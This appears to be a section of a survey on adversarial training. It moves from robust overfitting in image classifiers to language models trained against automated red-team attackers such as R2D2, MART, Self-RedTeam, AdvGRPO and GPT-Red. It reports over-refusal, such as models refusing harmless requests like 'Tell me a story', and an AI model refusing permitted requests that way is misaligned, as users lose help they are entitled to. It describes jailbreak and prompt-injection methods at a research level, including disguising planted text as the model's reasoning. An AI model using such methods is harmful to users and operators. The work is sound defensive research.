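$\hat{\mathcal{R}}$ is the robust risk on the training images, $P$ is a distribution over weights chosen before seeing the data, and $b$ is a positive constant. $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far training has moved the distribution over weights away from $P$.

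Xu and Zhang assume that $Q_t$ is Gaussian and that the loss is roughly quadratic nearby. In a direction where the loss has curvature $\lambda_i$ and the weights have variance $\sigma_i^2$, the spread adds $\frac12\lambda_i\sigma_i^2$ to the average training loss. A narrower spread reduces this added loss but raises the $D_{\text{KL}}$ term, which contains $-\log(\sigma_i^2)/(2b)$.

For training that has settled at a learning rate $\eta$ with momentum $\kappa$, they derive

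$$\lambda_i\sigma_i^2 = \frac{\eta\gamma_i}{(1-\kappa)\left(2-\frac{\eta\lambda_i}{1+\kappa}\right)}.$$

The noise $\gamma_i$ is the variance of the batch gradient in that direction. The formula holds only if the curvature stays below $2(1+\kappa)/\eta$. With the usual momentum of $\kappa = 0.9$, that limit is 38 at a learning rate $\eta$ of 0.1, 380 at 0.01 and 3,800 at 0.001. Training can therefore enter much more sharply curved regions at lower learning rates.

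In this account, a learning-rate drop first narrows the weights' distribution, which lowers the curvature penalty and briefly improves robustness. Training then moves the weights into more sharply curved regions, so the penalty rises again and robust test accuracy falls. Xu and Zhang also argue that a network can't reach a very low adversarial loss without high curvature in a few directions.

During adversarial training of a PreActResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the largest measured curvatures rose about fourfold from epoch 100 to epoch 150, after the first learning-rate drop, and the noise in those directions rose about twofold. In ordinary training, both fell almost to zero after the second drop. Adversarial weight perturbation kept both lower than standard adversarial training did, but its training loss stayed high, which may mean it restrains the weights too much.

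In the formula, noise matters more than Xu and Zhang's emphasis on curvature suggests. Suppose the curvature is 19 and the noise is 1. Dropping the learning rate from 0.1 to 0.01 lowers $\lambda_i\sigma_i^2$ from 1 to 0.053. If the curvature then rises fourfold and the noise doubles, the product rises to 0.125. Doubling the noise alone would have raised it to 0.105. At 0.125, the product is still only an eighth of its value before the drop. The increase may help explain why robustness declines from its peak, but it wouldn't make the final model worse than the one before the drop.

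Deep networks don't meet all of the formula's assumptions. It requires positive curvature in every direction, but trained networks usually have many nearly flat directions and some with negative curvature. It also assumes the noise and curvature have the same principal directions, which Xu and Zhang found to be largely true for the sharpest directions. They estimate at most the top 20 directions of a network with millions of weights and leave out several terms, so they use the result to diagnose changes during training, not to compute the full bound.

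Their curvature measurements also hold the attacks fixed while the weights change. This is the usual shortcut based on Danskin's theorem, but it leaves out any curvature caused by the attacks changing with the weights. So the measurements can't show how much of the effect comes from drift.

Xu and Zhang propose a version of adversarial weight perturbation that limits curvature except in the directions needed for robust features. If their account is right, this version should prevent robust overfitting while fitting the attacked training images better than the existing method does. To find out how much drift contributes, researchers could also measure the curvature twice, once with the attacks held fixed and once with new attacks after each small change in the weights.

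## Language models trained against attackers that are updated with them

The bounds in the previous section measure drift as a distance between images. Text has no comparable distance, because changing one word can reverse the meaning of a sentence. To train language models against attacks, researchers have had to find other ways to limit the attacker, search for attacks and update them as the model changes.

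Most of this work deals with *jailbreaks* and *prompt injections*. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to help with something it should refuse. A prompt injection is an instruction that someone plants in material the model reads during a task, such as an email or a web page, to make the model act against its user's wishes.

### What changes when the attack is text

Language models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. PGD can raise a pixel value slightly, but it can't replace a token with a slightly different one. An attacker who adds 20 tokens to the end of a prompt, from a vocabulary of 30,000, has more than $10^{89}$ suffixes to choose from.

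Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), one of the strongest search methods, uses gradients to help find better tokens. It takes 20 minutes to produce one attack on a model with 7 billion weights, according to *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024). Making eight new attacks for each of 500 weight updates would take more than 1,300 hours on one GPU.

Text attacks also have no perturbation budget in the usual sense. Researchers instead restrict which text the attacker may change, such as a suffix of fixed length or the body of one email, but the attacker can often write almost anything in that space.

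A prompt has many acceptable answers, unlike an image, which has one correct label, so a second model usually judges whether a response is harmful. The *attack success rate* is the share of attacks that produce a harmful response. A model that refuses every request has a rate of 0%, so a fair test also measures how often the model answers harmless requests.

The main training methods differ in how closely the attacks follow the model:

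| Method | Source of the attacks | When the attacks catch up with the model |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt pool | Search that improves stored prompts | A few search steps each time training uses a prompt |
| Perturbed embeddings | PGD on the model's representation of words | Before every weight update |
| Rounds | A second language model, or people | Once per round |
| Joint training | A language model that learns to attack | Every few updates, as the attacker learns |

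### Stored prompts and perturbed embeddings

Mazeika and colleagues made GCG affordable by improving old attacks instead of starting again, an idea they took from free adversarial training. Their method, R2D2, keeps a pool of 180 prompts, each paired with the harmful text it should produce. A training step goes like this:

1. Draw eight prompts at random from the pool.
2. Improve each one with five GCG steps against the current weights.
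3. Update the weights to make the harmful text less likely and a standard refusal more likely. The same update includes ordinary instructions and answers, to keep the model useful.

Every 50 updates, R2D2 also resets 20% of the pool to keep the prompts varied. On average, a prompt is selected about once every 22 updates and gets roughly 55 GCG steps before a reset. Most of the pool is therefore out of date at any moment, but each prompt gets a few new steps before the model trains on it, as in ATTA.

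After 500 updates, GCG succeeded against the R2D2 model 5.9% of the time, compared with 30.2% for Llama 2 13B Chat, the next most robust model. R2D2 helped less against attacks unlike GCG, such as those in which another language model rewrites the prompt. Mazeika and colleagues suggest that training may need to include several kinds of attack.

Some of this robustness came from refusing too much. Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024) found in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* that the R2D2 model refused "Tell me a story" but answered "Could you please tell me a story?" It also refused a command to give dangerous instructions but answered the same request when it was worded politely. The model had apparently learned to refuse the style of its training prompts more than their content. Common tests of usefulness had missed this because they left out the chat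 formatting that the safety tests used.

Xhonneux and colleagues attack a language model's embeddings instead of searching through text. An embedding is the list of numbers the model converts a token into before processing it. Their method, CAT, changes these numbers with ten gradient-sign steps and keeps each token's change within a small limit. This is almost the same as PGD on images, with new attacks before every update. One attack takes 20 forward and backward passes, compared with 2,570 for R2D2. *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) gives the same reason for using embeddings, that finding strong prompts takes too much computation.

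The altered embeddings usually don't correspond to any real text, so robustness to them might not carry over to real prompts. It did in one comparison, where PAIR, an attack in which a language model keeps rewriting the prompt, succeeded 10% of the time against a CAT model and 40% against the R2D2 model. But Xhonneux and colleagues tested only 40 harmful requests, and PAIR still often succeeded against two of their other CAT models. They also found a correlation of 0.99 between a model's loss under embedding attacks and its loss under GCG, but the significance level they report fits a sample of only four data points.

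In a variant of CAT, training with one attack step gave about as much robustness as training with ten, with no sign of catastrophic overfitting. The same fine-tuning without attacks gave no robustness.

Training a model against attacks on its internal activations can also make it refuse too often. In *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) tested a related method, LLM-LAT, on Llama 3.1 8B. The share of XSTest's harmless but harmful-looking requests that the model answered fell from 92.4% to 0.4%.

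### Rounds of attack and retraining

Ge, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *MART*, updated the attacks once per round. They started an attacker and a target from the same LLaMA model with 65 billion weights, and gave the attacker about 1,700 hand-written prompts to imitate. In each round:

1. The attacker writes new prompts similar to those that worked in the previous round.
2. The target answers them, and two reward models score the answers for safety and helpfulness.
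3. The attacker trains on the prompts that produced unsafe answers.
4. The target trains on those of its own answers that scored well for both safety and helpfulness.

After four rounds, the rate of unsafe answers to adversarial prompts fell by up to 84.7%, and helpfulness on ordinary prompts stayed about the same.

In ordinary adversarial training, an image classifier learns most from attacks that succeed, but in step 4 a MART target that gives only an unsafe answer has no good answer to learn from. In the first round, Ge and colleagues got extra safe answers by putting a safety instruction before the prompt. They later stopped because the instruction no longer helped much and tended to make the target overcautious.

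By the last round, safety had almost stopped improving and the target produced few new training examples, so Ge and colleagues sampled several answers to each prompt to get more. The target may have become safe, or the attacker may have stopped producing new kinds of attacks, since it was trained to imitate its earlier successful ones.

People can also write the attacks. *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit* (2021) compares three ways of collecting examples over many rounds for the task of deciding whether one statement follows from another. Crowd workers wrote examples with no model to fool, with a fixed model, or with a model that changed between rounds. Comparing the last two separates the benefit of updating the model that workers try to fool from the benefit of trying to fool any model at all. Studies of automated attackers also need a fixed-model control.

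### One model playing both sides

In reinforcement learning, a model produces an output, receives a numerical reward, and becomes more likely to produce outputs that earn high rewards. An attacker trained this way doesn't need to search from scratch for every prompt. Its weights retain what worked against earlier versions of the defender, so the attack distribution depends on those versions as well as the current one.

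Liu and colleagues' method, Self-RedTeam, uses one language model as both attacker and defender. It starts from 26,000 requests, half harmful and half harmless. The model first rewrites a request as the attacker, either disguising a harmful one or making a harmless one look suspicious, and then answers the result as the defender. A judge model rewards the defender for safe answers, for refusing harmful requests and for answering harmless ones. The attacker gets the opposite rewards, so it benefits when the defender refuses a harmless request. It also gets a reward for keeping harmful requests harmful and harmless ones harmless.

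They prove that if the two roles reach an equilibrium, the defender's answer to every prompt is safe according to the judge. The proof assumes that a refusal always scores zero. The defender can then always score at least zero by refusing, so at equilibrium the attacker has no prompt that brings the score below zero. But a defender that refuses everything also meets this guarantee. Training also may not reach an equilibrium, as the cycling in the two-feature example showed.

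To test whether updating the attacker during training helps, Liu and colleagues trained another copy of the defender on a fixed set of attacks. With Qwen2.5-14B, attacks from the WildJailbreak collection succeeded 74.2% of the time before training, 50.5% after training on fixed attacks and 37.2% after self-play. On DAN, a collection of role-play jailbreaks, attacks succeeded about equally often against the two trained models, at 10.4% and 10.6%. Both models also trained on ordinary conversations. Without the conversations, self-play lowered the WildJailbreak success rate to 27.2%, but the model's win rate on a test of general helpfulness fell from 36.9% to 21.0%.

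Self-play also kept the attacks more varied. When the attacker trained against a fixed defender, 86.3% of its attacks used the same tactic, while in self-play no tactic accounted for more than 30%. The attacker facing the fixed defender also often changed what its original request asked for, which helps explain its high success rate.

On all three Qwen models tested, self-play lowered the success rates of three attack methods that adapt to their target, but the strongest attack still succeeded 62% to 80% of the time.

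Several similar methods appeared in early 2026. *Be Your Own Red Teamer* (2026) also has one model play both attacker and defender, and gives the two roles opposite rewards based on a judge's score from 1 to 5. *MAGIC* (2026) sets up a game in which an attacker and a defender evolve together, and *TriPlay-RL* (2026) uses three roles.

### Giving the attacker a head start

*Learning to Attack and Defend* (Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues, 2026) uses separate models for the attacker and the defender. Its method, AdvGRPO, first trains the attacker alone against GPT-4.1, then alternates between ten updates of the attacker and ten of the defender. The defender also receives harmless requests and earns a reward for answering them helpfully.

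The head start matters because of how the reward works. For each harmful request, the attacker makes several attempts. The training algorithm, GRPO, compares each attempt's reward $r_g$ with the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of the group:

$$\hat A_g = \frac{r_g - \mu}{\sigma}.$$

If one attempt in four succeeds, with rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0, the successful attempt gets a value of 1.73 and the others get −0.58. The attacker learns to write more prompts like the successful one. If all four fail, the rewards are equal, $\sigma$ is zero, and the method sets all the values to zero, so neither side learns anything from whether the attacks succeeded. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that an untrained attacker soon reaches the point where all its attempts fail, because refusing weak attacks is easier than inventing good ones.

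This curriculum runs in the opposite direction to most image curricula. Training for image classifiers often starts with weakened attacks because a new network can fail to learn against full-strength PGD. Here the defender is already a capable language model, so the curriculum helps the attacker instead.

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the parts of their method by removing one at a time, with three training runs for each version. The table shows attack success rates, except in the last column, which gives the share of harmless XSTest requests the model answered. Figures after ± are standard deviations.

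| Version | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | DAN | XSTest, answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 4.9% ± 1.2 | 21.8% ± 5.4 | 22.9% ± 5.8 | 95.6% ± 1.8 |
| No head start | 7.1% ± 1.5 | 32.1% ± 16.9 | 29.4% ± 6.0 | 96.9% ± 1.0 |
| Roles alternate every update | 6.0% ± 1.8 | 22.9% ± 6.6 | 28.2% ± 5.9 | 96.3% ± 1.0 |
| Rewards combined before comparison | 5.9% ± 5.0 | 30.4% ± 14.9 | 27.3% ± 4.3 | 96.8% ± 2.1 |

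The version without a head start did worse on all three sets of attacks, but the evidence is weak. The ten-point difference on WildJailbreak is about as large as its standard error. Every version had 300 steps of joint training, so attackers with a head start had more training in total. The benefit may come from that extra training, regardless of when it happened.

Alternating between the attacker and the language model after every update instead of every ten made little clear difference. By contrast, even a few extra steps between attacks greatly reduced the robustness of the linear classifier that Balcan and colleagues studied. One possible reason is that each fine-tuning update changes a language model's behaviour much less than each training step changes the classifier's.

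Bullwinkel and colleagues also compared several ways of training Qwen2.5-7B. They took the figures for Self-RedTeam and AdvGame from Paulus and colleagues, who developed AdvGame. AdvGame trains two separate models on pairs of better and worse outputs.

| Training | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | DAN | XSTest, answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 18.8% | 85.9% | 39.3% | 95.6% |
| Self-RedTeam | 16.8% | 41.1% | 36.6% | 82.8% |
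| AdvGame | 4.7% | 8.5% | 10.3% | 81.2% |
| AdvGRPO, 7B attacker | 8.1% | 31.7% | 25.7% | 95.6% |
| AdvGRPO, 14B attacker | 4.7% | 21.2% | 24.0% | 93.6% |

AdvGame resisted the most attacks but refused almost a fifth of the harmless XSTest requests, so some of its advantage may come from refusing more. The larger AdvGRPO attacker produced a more robust defender than the smaller one, but the share of requests the model answered in a second harmless set fell from 95.6% to 88.8%.

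The figures for Self-RedTeam are uncertain. For the same original model, Liu and colleagues report that it answered 96.0% of the harmless XSTest requests and that 48.9% of WildJailbreak attacks succeeded. Differences between versions of the method may explain this.

### When the attacks become too similar

A defender can become robust to a narrow set of attacks while remaining vulnerable to others, much as FGSM-trained classifiers can fail under PGD. In AdvGRPO, the attacker increasingly relied on a few ways of presenting its requests, even though the defender was also changing. Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest that this narrowing is why the defender did poorly on DAN.

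Researchers tried two remedies that encourage more varied word choices. One helped slightly but was hard to tune, and the other left the dominant strategy in place. An attacker can phrase the same trick in many ways, so the researchers propose rewarding new strategies instead of new wording.

Liu and colleagues' attacks stayed varied, so joint training doesn't always cause this narrowing. They trained on far more requests, some of them harmless, and used a different learning algorithm. Any of these differences could explain the variety.

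Training the attacker against several defenders may be a better solution. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes an OpenAI model trained to find prompt injections and jailbreaks. Early attackers, trained against one defender, often settled on a narrow class of attacks. With many defenders that resist different attacks, the attacker has to find each one's weaknesses. In one experiment with nine fixed defenders, attacks that worked on one often failed on others.

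GPT-Red can edit only a limited part of what the defender reads, such as one search result. It can test attacks on the defender and revise them before submitting a final version. The attacker and defenders then both learn from the outcome. Wallace and colleagues contrast this with most earlier automated attackers, which either were not trained as attackers or were trained on narrow goals in few settings. They include the attacker in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) in this group.

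To see whether the attacker itself must keep learning, they trained smaller defenders against three kinds of attacker:

1. A fixed language model that writes attacks without testing them.
2. The same kind of fixed model, with the ability to test and revise its attacks against the current defender.
3. An attacker that trains alongside the defender.

The third attacker gave the fastest improvement and the most robust final defender. The second attacker's prompts were also up to date, so current attacks alone don't explain the result. Continuing to train the attacker seems to provide a further benefit, although it also uses more computation.

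### Cycling, forgetting and release-by-release training

The attacker's success rate in these experiments rose and fell repeatedly. Wallace and colleagues attribute each fall to the defender learning to resist one strategy before the attacker found another. That pattern could also come from cycling, in which the defender forgets an old strategy and the attacker returns to it.

Two other results are evidence against cycling. The defender's robustness on held-out tests rose fairly steadily. Wallace and colleagues also tested attackers and defenders saved at different times against each other, and later attackers did better than earlier ones against nearly all the defenders. If defenders had been forgetting how to resist early strategies, early attackers might have done better than later ones against some of the newer defenders. But the test covered only one type of task, in which the attacker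 tries to override a model's higher-priority instructions.

OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 on attacks from GPT-Red, and had trained each main model since GPT-5.2 on attacks from earlier versions of GPT-Red. Across releases, this is closer to training in rounds than to one continuous game.

One kind of attack that GPT-Red found disguises planted text as the model's own reasoning. GPT-5.6 resisted 95.9% of these attacks, while GPT-5.1 resisted 5.2%. The two models differ in many other ways, so training against GPT-Red may not account for the whole improvement. When GPT-Red could query GPT-5.6 and revise its attacks in an unfamiliar set of tasks, it succeeded less than 4% of the time. But GPT-5.6 had trained on attacks from GPT-Red, and an attacker that uses different methods might do better. GPT-5.6 also resisted every attack in a set that people wrote for a 2025 competition. Those attacks are more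 independent of GPT-Red, but they targeted other models.

### Attack length and strength

For attacks that add a suffix to a prompt, length gives a simple measure of strength, because a longer suffix gives the attacker more possibilities. *Short-length Adversarial Training Helps LLMs Defend Long-length Jailbreak Attacks* (2025) proves a bound for a simplified kind of language model, a linear transformer. If training uses suffixes of length $M_{\text{train}}$ and the test uses suffixes of length $M_{\text{test}}$, the bound on the model's error under attack grows with

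$$\frac{\sqrt{M_{\text{test}}}}{M_{\text{train}}}.$$

If the attacker's suffixes become four times as long, the training suffixes only need to double, because robustness depends on the ratio of the square root of the attack suffix length to the training suffix length. Training on 20 tokens and testing on 100 gives a ratio of 0.5, as does training on 40 and testing on 400. In experiments with real language models, the attack success rate rose with this ratio.

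Searching for short suffixes takes less compute, so this result favours training on weaker attacks than the model will face. The bound compares suffix lengths that stay fixed throughout training, so it doesn't show whether lengthening them during training would help. It also doesn't apply to attacks that rewrite the whole prompt, where length is a poor indicator of strength.

Results from models that handle both images and text also suggest that the hardest adversarial examples aren't always the best to train on. In *Dynamic Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Robust Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), training on only the hardest examples lowered accuracy on VStar, a visual test, by more than four points, while training on a mix of difficulties worked better. The experiment measured ordinary task performance, not resistance to jailbreaks.

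GPT-5.6 is a larger example of a model trained on weaker attacks. Wallace and colleagues ranked a set of GPT-Red's attacks by how often they succeeded, trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half and kept the stronger half for testing. On the stronger half and on tasks left out of training, GPT-5.6 resisted between just over 50% and 89% of the attacks. Training another copy on both halves would show how much robustness GPT-5.6 lost by not being trained on the stronger attacks.
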